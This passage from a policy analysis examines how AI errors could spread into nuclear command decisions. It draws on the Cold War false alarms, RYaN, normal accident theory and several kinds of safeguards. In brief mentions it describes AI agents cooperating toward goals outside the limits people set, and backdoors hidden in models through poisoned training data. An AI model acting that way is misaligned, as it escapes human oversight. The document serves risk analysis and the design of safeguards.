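The American incidents of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented. Officers at four command posts received warning data: NORAD, the Pentagon's war room, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. They discussed a suspicious signal by telephone in a "missile display conference". If it still looked threatening, they called a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior officials and could order steps to protect the forces. Senators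 Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the alarms, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that nobody had ever called the next stage, a "missile attack conference", which would have brought in the president.

### November 1979: test data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack that existed only in a test scenario. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which collects declassified documents on the false alarms, reports that NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and that the simulated data somehow moved to the regular warning display. Newspapers had reported instead that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander, Hartinger, told the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had not reproduced the failure (Hartinger 1980).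 The cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

The fault began in testing, which is a maintenance job, and reached early warning because NORAD did both on the same system. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the segment that took in the test data processed missile warnings and also handled logistics and personnel. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of funds. After the incident, the military spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

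The false attack appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that none of them had raised their alert level. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to military records, but he also wanted to show that the system was under control.

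Officers caught the error because SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the sensors. According to Brown's account, which Odom passed on to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at both places noticed inconsistencies within a minute. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Officials concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

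Brown's account weakens Lin's claim that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the test data for an attack. A system fed only by NORAD's computers might well have made that mistake, but one that also received the direct data could have noticed the same contradiction the officers did.

Brown also told Carter that new rules for connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of a similar incident. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real twice in two days, by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On March 5, the computer at a new radar not yet in service classified a simulated target as real. On March 6, staff at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Generals were monitoring both tests, and everyone involved in the second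 had received 72 hours' notice. Because the tests were closely supervised, staff recognized both errors immediately, and no forces reacted.

### June 1980: a failed computer chip

The next fault began in communications. NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip in the equipment that prepared these messages failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

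In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the first sign of the fault came on May 28. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup command post's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. The display cleared, but a few minutes later it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false report, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

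The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a result. According to a fact sheet that National Security Adviser Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, the president's command plane had also taxied into position for takeoff before a watch officer told the crew to wait. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false report, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

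NORAD was responsible for judging whether an attack was real, but its staff could not see the false missiles because their display received its data by another route. They also had no display of what NORAD was sending to the other command posts.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts nevertheless recognized the data as false within minutes. The officers could tell because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

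The fault reached the bombers so quickly because a standing instruction required SAC's duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of a missile attack. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained to Carter that bombers no longer stayed in the air around the clock and needed a head start to escape an attack, so their alert level had to rise after any warning, however unlikely it seemed. The instruction made sense for protecting the bombers, but it also meant that a broken chip could lead crews to start their engines.

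The attempt to find the fault caused another alert. Engineers installed software to catch the error, then ran the computers as they had on June 3, hoping to reproduce it. On June 6 the error returned, the new software did not stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and added a display of its outgoing messages. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), SAC would also now wait to raise its alert level until either NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning system or the sensors' direct data showed an attack. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding.

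### RYaN: sorting signs of a surprise attack

In 1981 Soviet intelligence services began looking for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The program, called RYaN from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, was a form of strategic warning and had no direct connection to missile sensors. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov said the KGB's main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike.

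The Soviet Union used a computer model to help assess the danger. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a declassified 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The report describes a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements and over 200 KGB employees who entered new data. It says the model was supposed to measure the balance of power objectively and, if Soviet strength fell far enough, warn that the Soviet Union might need to consider attacking first.

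Such a model can calculate correctly and still mislead, because people choose its elements, weights and input reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that officers abroad had sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Leaders could then have taken the reports as independent confirmation of their fears.

These fears may have affected nuclear forces in November 1983, when NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that during the exercise, Soviet forces in East Germany kept nuclear-armed fighter-bombers on alert around the clock. Leonard Perroots, an American general who headed Air Force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising the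 American alert level. His advice may have prevented each side from reacting to the other's alert, but he did not know how worried Moscow was.

The link between RYaN and the alert is an inference, and historians dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. In a study of the program, the CIA (1997) judged that the fears were largely genuine. Documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that some leaders exaggerated the danger, partly to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Western Europe. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) rejects the usual account of the crisis. RYaN is therefore good evidence that a government will use a computer model to help judge the risk of war, but weaker evidence that the model's errors nearly caused a war.

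### January 1995: a notice that went to the wrong place

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's warning radars. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm went up the chain of command and activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to authorize a nuclear launch. Within minutes, officers had tracked the rocket long enough to see that it was not heading for Russia.

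The fault in 1995 was in passing on a routine notice. The radar detected a real rocket, and no computer or sensor had to fail. Saltini considers AI less risky for routing messages because an operator can see whether a message has arrived. But the 1995 notice did arrive in Moscow, so the sender had no reason to think anything was wrong. Software that sorted such notices could make the same mistake by classifying one as scientific correspondence.

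The evidence for this case is thinner than for the American ones. Russia has published no comparable investigation, and much of the story comes from what Russian officials told journalists. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase, but specialists disagree about whether he seriously considered a launch.

### Faults that did not cross

Some serious faults do not spread to other tasks. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The plane flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake. The warheads had gone without the required security, so someone might have stolen or damaged them. But the error could not have created a false warning or a launch order, because the people who moved the missiles did not supply data to a warning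 center and the crew thought the missiles were unarmed.

In September 1983, a fault began within early warning and did not cross from another task, yet the incident was among the most dangerous of the Cold War. A new Soviet satellite system wrongly registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with so few missiles.

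A similar but better documented error occurred in the United States on October 3, 1979, when a West Coast radar detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom joined a conference call at four in the morning, found it "chilling", and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to be left.

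Hart and Goldwater's figures allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of fault. From January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences about sensor detections that might have threatened North America. False data from computers or communications equipment was much rarer, at two or three cases a year by NORAD's estimate. Yet only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and two of them began outside early warning: the test data in November 1979 and the failed chip in June 1980. The other two came from the falling rocket part and a Soviet training launch. (GAO also lists such a conference for June 6, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm stayed below that level.)

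Four alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but the senators counted every threat assessment conference in the period, so these four were not chosen for being well known. The faults from outside may have gone so far because they bypassed the comparison between satellites and radars. The falling rocket part looked like one missile, while the corrupted data showed hundreds or thousands.

### What the record supports

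These cases show that a fault in a supporting task can spread to other tasks, but not how often this happens. NORAD kept no records of false data from its equipment before June 1980, and faults that stay within a maintenance shop rarely become widely known. The Soviet and Russian records are even less complete.

In these cases, faults spread when a supporting task shared computers with early warning, sent it data or supplied information that its crews needed, which suggests that such tasks need more care. The mishandling of missiles at Minot involved none of these links. It is therefore easier to defend a low-risk rating for AI that tracks warheads in storage than for AI that updates software at a warning center, even though both tasks count as maintenance.

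Machine learning could make a fault easier or harder to notice. Software that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensor data could have caught the failed chip in seconds. But people could also see that the chip's output was nonsense, because different displays showed different numbers and missiles had supposedly landed without exploding. A machine learning system that made a mistake might show every command post the same plausible attack.

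### Safeguards or luck

None of these faults led to a launch, and officials at the time credited the safeguards. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people recognized the computer's errors and prevented any irreversible action. They stressed that starting the bombers' engines was far from ordering an attack, which would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. Brown advised Carter to tell the public that there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data.

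Six days earlier, Brown had told Carter privately that the situation was "very serious" and that the false alarms had further weakened his confidence in NORAD's computers. He still believed the safeguards would prevent an attack based on false information, but he worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real warning.

Others give more credit to luck. The Arms Control Association says the world was lucky that Cold War false alarms did not start a nuclear war. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan points out that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Officers might then have launched the bombers, or done worse.

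The Soviet Union might also have reacted to the American alerts. After the November 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. But when journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, a defense official would not rule out a chain reaction.

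Counting the March and May 1980 errors, eight faults crossed from one task to another, and none led to a launch. By the formula used earlier for testing, that record is compatible with a launch risk as high as 31% per fault, even if all eight were equally dangerous, so it cannot settle the argument.

The American cases show that both explanations are partly right. In June 1980, officers were lucky that the chip produced such implausible numbers. In November 1979, the test data was designed to look like a real attack, but officers still recognized it as false within minutes. In both cases, a deliberate safeguard let them compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. If an AI system merged the two before officers saw either, they could not make the comparison that exposed both errors.

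## Whether the tasks can be kept separate

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, faults spread from one task to another through shared computers and message lines. An AI's error could also spread through a sentence in an intelligence summary or a number in a readiness report, even if the two tasks shared no equipment. In both years, officers recognized the alarms as false partly by checking data directly from the sensors. Someone who reads a wrong sentence in a summary may have no similar data to check it against.

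AI could therefore influence decisions about launch, targeting and attack assessment even if a government kept it out of those tasks. An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) similarly said that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and changes what commanders believe.

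### Indirect pathways

Shanahan's 2025 article describes four indirect pathways: errors that cascade between connected systems, AI in conventional systems next to NC3, language models in ordinary staff work, and AI agents.

A cascade begins when a flawed model or an attacker produces an error and connected systems pass it on. Two programs that read the same database will both take in a corrupted entry, and a shared network can carry the result to a third. Shanahan expects small errors to have disproportionate effects once several models use each other's output. He also warns of emergent behavior, unprogrammed results that arise only when the parts interact, so testing each model alone might not reveal them. Officers under stress may trust the output and act on it, and their actions then become new data for the same models. An adversary could start a cascade, for instance with a fabricated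 video of a leader or disinformation meant to alter the indicators used in strategic warning.

Conventional systems carry the same risks, but nuclear commanders may not know that AI shaped the information those systems supply. This route into nuclear decisions is probably growing fastest. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, all of which can influence nuclear decisions from outside NC3.

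Shanahan thinks people underestimate the risk from language models because the models seem so distant from nuclear weapons. He wants leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. But someone summarizing reports for a conventional exercise may not know that a nuclear planner will later use the summary, so a disclosure rule would have to cover that person too.

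AI agents could link systems that engineers never connected. An agent assigned to explain a parts shortage might query an operations database, copy what it found and send it to another office. Shanahan also fears that models and agents might work together toward goals outside the limits people set for them.

Tasks can also become linked when they rely on the same model or supplier. If maintenance crews, intelligence analysts and planners all use versions of one model, a bad update could mislead all of them in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation. They could also all lose the model at once. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, including Claude, the model used with Maven. Shanahan discussed the decision in CNAS's *The Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026). A military that suddenly had to replace a model used in many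 offices might install substitutes before testing them.

The other way an error can pass from one task to another is through readiness figures. O'Brien (2017), in *Constrained Cognition*, writes that leaders in a limited nuclear war would rely mainly on intelligence about the adversary and reports on the state of their own forces and of vital national targets. Maintenance software, which performs the task that analysts rate safest, would supply some of the information in those reports. Suppose a planner preparing a strike option wants at least a 90% chance that a missile works and reaches a target. If each missile has a 90% chance of doing so, one is enough. If a fault in the maintenance software lowers that estimate to 70%, the planner needs two, because the estimated chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.3², or 91%.

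### A constructed example

The following case is invented. It begins with an image-sorting tool, which most analysts would accept, and ends with a president's briefing.

During a crisis, the tool examines satellite photographs of an adversary's missile base. It labels several tanker trucks "possible fueling, 70% confidence". The trucks are in fact carrying water to a fire. An analyst with hundreds of other items to review looks at the picture, finds the label reasonable and approves it.

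That evening, an officer at a regional conventional command uses a language model to condense the day's reports. The summary includes the sentence "The adversary is fueling missiles at one base," without the confidence score or any mention of the tool. An intelligence agency quotes the summary in its own report. A separate program that estimates the adversary's readiness takes the original label from the database and raises its estimate.

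The strategic warning staff now have three items: the marked photograph, the agency's report and the higher readiness score. They conclude that preparations for an attack are likely. Targeting software moves the base up its list because fueled missiles might soon leave, and an officer approves the change. The president's briefing says several sources show preparations for a launch and one option would destroy the missiles before they move.

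A person approved each important step, and no AI system assessed an incoming attack or ordered a launch. But the staff counted one mistake three times. Suppose they began with a 1% estimate that the adversary was preparing to attack, and that each item was five times as likely to appear if it was preparing as if it was not. For *n* independent items:

odds after the evidence = (1/99) × 5ⁿ

Three independent items would raise the chance of preparations to about 56%, while one would raise it to about 5%. The staff had one item that looked like three, so 5% was the right figure even if nobody had yet discovered the fire.

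Real intelligence staff can catch this kind of error by asking where a report came from, and some would phone the regional command. The example shows that an error could travel this way, but not how often one would. Reports about the Minab strike suggest that staff working quickly can leave an old record unchecked even when they have had a chance to prepare.

### Why small faults spread

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that the theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways that operators did not expect and may not see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means the links between parts are so fast or direct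 that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

Interactions among NC3 systems are hard to foresee because there are so many possible combinations. American NC3 reportedly consists of 250 systems, which could form 31,125 pairs and about 2.6 million groups of three. Most of these systems never interact directly, but engineers cannot test even a small share of the larger combinations. The count also excludes every conventional system that supplies information to NC3.

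Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear forces, using formerly classified archives, according to Princeton University Press. In the abstract of *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons why organizations that manage nuclear weapons cannot be perfectly safe. In a complex organization, extra safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures, in which one fault disables or misleads several safeguards at once. When systems are tightly coupled, one failure soon causes others. Members of the organization also protect their own interests, which limits what they learn from accidents. An AI program that checks another AI program's work is this kind of extra safety device, and if both were built from the same model, they may miss the same errors.

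Other researchers, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams, replied that some organizations run hazardous systems with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features these organizations are supposed to share, including backup channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training, and a habit of learning from near misses. American warning centers have several of these features. Their officers train continuously, and NORAD changed its message format and procedures after the failed chip.

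Dulac and colleagues object that the organizations in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers split the airspace into sectors, restricted the handoffs between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone landings in bad weather, but in war it may have to accept more risk because safety is no longer the main goal.

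Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. In 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Dulac and colleagues say simpler, looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though somewhat less efficiently.

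Keeping the tasks separate in NC3 is a design choice. A warning center could refuse an automatic feed from an image-sorting tool and accept only reports that an analyst had written after looking at the photograph, though this would be slower. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) observes that many of AI's risks and benefits in nuclear operations are closely connected. Speed is a clear example, because the quick link that makes the tool valuable also gives people less time to stop its errors.

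### When several alarms arrive together

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken wrote that the danger lay in combinations of events. He thought a single technical failure was very unlikely to cause a nuclear war in peacetime. NORAD and other commands had dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. But he argued that the superpowers had tied their warning systems so closely to their weapons that a small disturbance could have effects throughout the force. A conventional army can lose one unit and fight on, but a single submarine may destroy many of a nuclear force's bombers or kill the national leadership, so nuclear commanders have to react to every small threat.

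Bracken's best example comes from the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The reports seemed related because they arrived together. General Andrew Goodpaster at the White House reportedly feared that the events might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In fact, the jets were swans, the fighters were a smaller group escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

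Such coincidences become much more common when there is more activity to report. Suppose alarming but innocent reports arrive at random, at an average of *m* per day. The chance of four or more in one day is:

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6)

At one report a week, this happens about once in 180 years, but at two a day it happens about one day in seven. AI could raise *m* considerably by searching many more sources, or lower it by matching the fleet with its published exercise schedule. The net effect depends on whether the AI dismisses more false leads than it finds.

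Bracken also described the American and Soviet forces as parts of one system, because each side's sensors monitored the other's alerts. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the planes. The Soviets apparently noticed, and the submarines soon withdrew. This was a single event outside a crisis, and the signal worked. During a crisis, each side might treat the other's precautions as preparations to attack and raise its own alert again. If an AI error caused the first dispersal, its effects would then spread to another country's forces, where American safeguards could not stop them.

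### Entanglement with conventional forces

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, networks or bases. A Carnegie Endowment study by Russian and Chinese research teams uses the term "entanglement" more broadly, to include missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. An important example is American early warning satellites, which detect nuclear attacks but also trigger defenses against conventional missiles, according to an article in War on the Rocks. An enemy in a conventional war would therefore have a reason to disable them even if it did not intend to use nuclear weapons.

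James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment identified two ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. In "misinterpreted warning", the victim takes the attack on its satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike. In the "damage-limitation window", the victim fears that it is losing the sensors and links it would need to destroy or intercept the enemy's nuclear weapons, so it may escalate while it can still use those systems.

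AI can contribute to a nuclear response even if it is kept out of NC3. A conventional targeting tool might recommend striking a radar or communications center because it supports enemy air defenses, if the tool has no record that nuclear forces also use it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons following AI-enabled targeting plans could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke a nuclear response. In that case, the attacker's use of AI for an accepted task would lead to a nuclear decision by the state it attacked.

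Acton writes in the Nautilus Institute's *For Better or for Worse* that early warning systems able to track long-range hypersonic gliders may become more likely targets. AI that made early warning satellites good at tracking these gliders would give an enemy another reason to attack them.

Some countries may have less separation to preserve. *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, an opinion article on Space4Peace, offers the impression that India uses available communication satellites for its nuclear forces where it can, to save money. If this is right, an adversary that jammed an ordinary communications satellite could unintentionally interrupt India's nuclear command.

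### What an adversary can see

Suppose the United States used AI for maintenance and message routing but kept it out of attack assessment. Russian and Chinese analysts would see budget documents, contracts and speeches about faster decisions, but they could not see whether the software's output reached attack assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons. Lin similarly points out that an inspector cannot easily tell what a computer does.

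Defining the separation in words would not help much either. Su and colleagues report in SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) that states lack shared definitions of "human in the loop", "human control" and similar terms. Shanahan said in 2026 that no other nuclear power organizes its nuclear decisions exactly as the United States does. Officials in Moscow or Beijing might therefore take a promise to keep AI out of "NC3" to cover different systems, or might not recognize the category at all.

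Shanahan thinks the mere perception that a country is adding AI to nuclear command could be destabilizing. An internal limit on which tasks AI performs still protects a country from its own errors, even if other countries doubt it. But it does little to reassure a rival, which has to plan for the possibility that the limit doesn't exist.

### Ways to keep the tasks apart

The case for separation is stronger than these routes may suggest. Air traffic control shows that designers can deliberately make the parts of a complicated system less dependent on each other, and the separate sensor data available during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 shows that this can work in nuclear warning too. Governments have several tools for keeping tasks apart, and each blocks different routes.

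| Safeguard | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Faults and intrusions that arrive over a connection | Flaws already inside a model; reports that people carry across |
| One-way data link | Errors and commands that travel backward | False data moving in the permitted direction |
| Independent sensors | One corrupted source of warning data | Intelligence and readiness reports; one model interpreting both sensors |
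| Labels for AI use | Summaries whose machine origin is lost | Errors that readers accept despite the label |
| Two-person rule | One person's mistaken or unauthorized action | A false briefing that both people believe |
| Automated firebreak | Forbidden actions by an AI agent | Bad advice |
| Fail-safe review | Shared models, suppliers and connections that nobody had noticed | Changes made after the review; an adversary's reaction |

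Isolating a network removes the physical connection through which a fault could spread or an attacker could enter, but it doesn't fix a model that was faulty when technicians installed it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that poisoned training data and tampered code can hide backdoors, weaknesses that an attacker can trigger later. An isolated warning system still has to receive sensor data, so the trigger could be a pattern in an image. Isolation also cannot stop an officer from reading a summary on one network and repeating it on another.

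A one-way data link is hardware that can send data in only one direction, such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A warning center could use such a link to send equipment logs to a maintenance program, and the program could not alter the warning data. But the center also needs to receive satellite and intelligence data. A one-way link for that data would protect the sources from the center's errors, but it would still let false reports in.

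The two-sensor calculation showed that independent sensors protect the steps after a launch, as long as staff see each sensor's data before software combines them. These sensors would not have helped in the constructed example, because the briefing concerned an attack that had not begun, and radar cannot confirm an intention to attack.

Labels would have helped if they had given the original source of each claim. Staff could then have seen that the photograph, the agency report and the readiness score all came from one mark on one image. A label that said only "AI-assisted" would have helped much less. Readers will probably stop noticing that label once most documents carry it.

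The two-person rule, like the use of two sensors, depends on independent checks. Two officers who rely on the same screen may both accept the same false message. The rule still protects very well against one officer acting alone, which is its main purpose.

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes that nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks", which would prevent AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would suit AI agents, since software can refuse an agent's command to change an alert level or retarget a missile. Engineers would first have to specify which actions to block, and a firebreak could not block persuasive text. His organization is also working on firebreaks in a wider sense with a research group at Berkeley and the European Leadership Network. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, which describes the project, calls earlier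 recommendations on these risks "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to test specific measures in exercises, beginning with the American system.

Fail-safe reviews are meant to find the routes that nobody planned. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that aim to make nuclear weapons and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Williams argues that AI undermines earlier reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can adequately test the technology. She adds that few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations, so a review team would need specialists in each.

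Such a review could discover that three offices depend on one supplier, which none of the other safeguards would reveal. But it could quickly become outdated, because the supplier might replace a model within months of its approval. A review limited to formal NC3 would also miss the regional command in the constructed example, where the confidence score disappeared.

Together, these measures could close most machine-to-machine routes. They do much less to close routes through people, because leaders need information from outside NC3 and staff have to condense it for them.

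### Rating the path

It is therefore better to rate each path from an AI's output to a decision than to rate each task. A program that predicts failures in missile parts deserves a low-risk rating when its output is used to order spares. If the same output also enters the readiness figures that planners use, that second path needs its own rating. A sensitive task can also include a lower-risk path. Early warning is sensitive, but if AI studies old warning data to improve officers' training, its errors would have to pass through months of teaching before they could affect a judgment about a real alarm.

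To rate a path, an assessor would ask what decision it leads to and how long people have to make that decision. The assessor would also check whether anyone along the path compares the output with evidence from another source, and whether the final reader can tell where the output came from. In the constructed example, the path from the image tool to the briefing fails both of these checks, although every task along it had a human reviewer.

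There are many paths to trace, but working backward from the few decisions that matter most makes the job more manageable. These decisions are raising an alert, calling the president, choosing an option and sending the order. Assessors could list the information that reaches each one and follow every item to its origin. Shanahan asks for something similar, a map of AI's possible influences that ranges from the most likely to the most dangerous. The map would never be complete, since people improvise in a crisis and may get information by telephone from someone who isn't on any chart.

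Ratings by task are still useful because they are quick to make and help an agency decide which programs to trace first. They are also the right form for a ban on automated launch, because every nuclear strike requires a launch order.

Even careful assessors can trace an error's effects only within their own country. For example, American assessors could trace a faulty readiness report to the bombers that dispersed because of it, but not to the orders Moscow gave after its satellites detected the bombers leaving.

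## Where governments have drawn the line

An AI error in one country can lead another to raise its alert level, so each nuclear power has an interest in how the others use AI. Seven of the nine have publicly accepted some form of human control over nuclear weapons or decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. Some of these statements cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warning and advice that come before it.

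### "Informing and executing"

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that major powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". That commitment would have allowed AI to perform every task before authorization.

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They did so in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes them, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. Two months later, the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for the same actions, whether the president was deciding to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

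"Executing" covers the work that follows a decision, such as sending, authenticating and carrying out the order. "Informing" covers the work that leads up to it, including warning assessment, because NORAD's judgment about whether an attack is under way is clearly critical to informing the president. It also covers the STRATCOM commander's briefing and probably the preparation of strike options.

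The promise does not keep AI out of any of these tasks. Software already turns radar measurements into missile tracks without a person approving each one, and the three governments presumably did not mean to end that. The promise most naturally means that a person must judge the result before it reaches the president. General O'Shaughnessy's 2020 proposal to put a human on the loop for missile detection would be hard to reconcile with that, because a warning could go forward without anyone's approval.

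The word "critical" is the most open to dispute. In the hypothetical example of the mislabeled tanker trucks, nobody would have called the label critical when the analyst approved it, but it shaped the president's briefing. The promise would not normally cover predicting failures in missile parts, but it might cover a readiness figure based on those predictions.

In October 2024, a White House framework on AI in national security turned the American promise into a rule for federal agencies, barring them from using AI to remove the human from these actions. The Trump administration has since made the same commitment, saying in a May 2026 report for the next NPT review conference that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions.

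The 2026 version leaves out the words "all actions critical to". This may just be loose drafting, but it affects what the promise covers. Officials can no longer exclude a task by calling it uncritical, but they could argue that one human somewhere in the process of informing the president is enough. The 2022 text required a human for every critical action.

### Narrower and vaguer commitments

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that such statements were modest progress. The wording doesn't cover warning or advice, so an AI system could assess an attack, write the options and recommend one without violating the statement, as long as a president approved the choice.

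In section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This principle applies after the president has decided, so it would rule out software that launched missiles with no crew involved, but it does not require a person to assess warnings of an attack.

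The other statements are harder to match to tasks. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, which leaves room for AI in any supporting task. China said in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. Russia's report for the 2026 review conference gives people's involvement and judgment "a decisive role" in nuclear weapons matters. It doesn't say what that role consists of, so the wording could cover everything from maintenance to launch, or very little.

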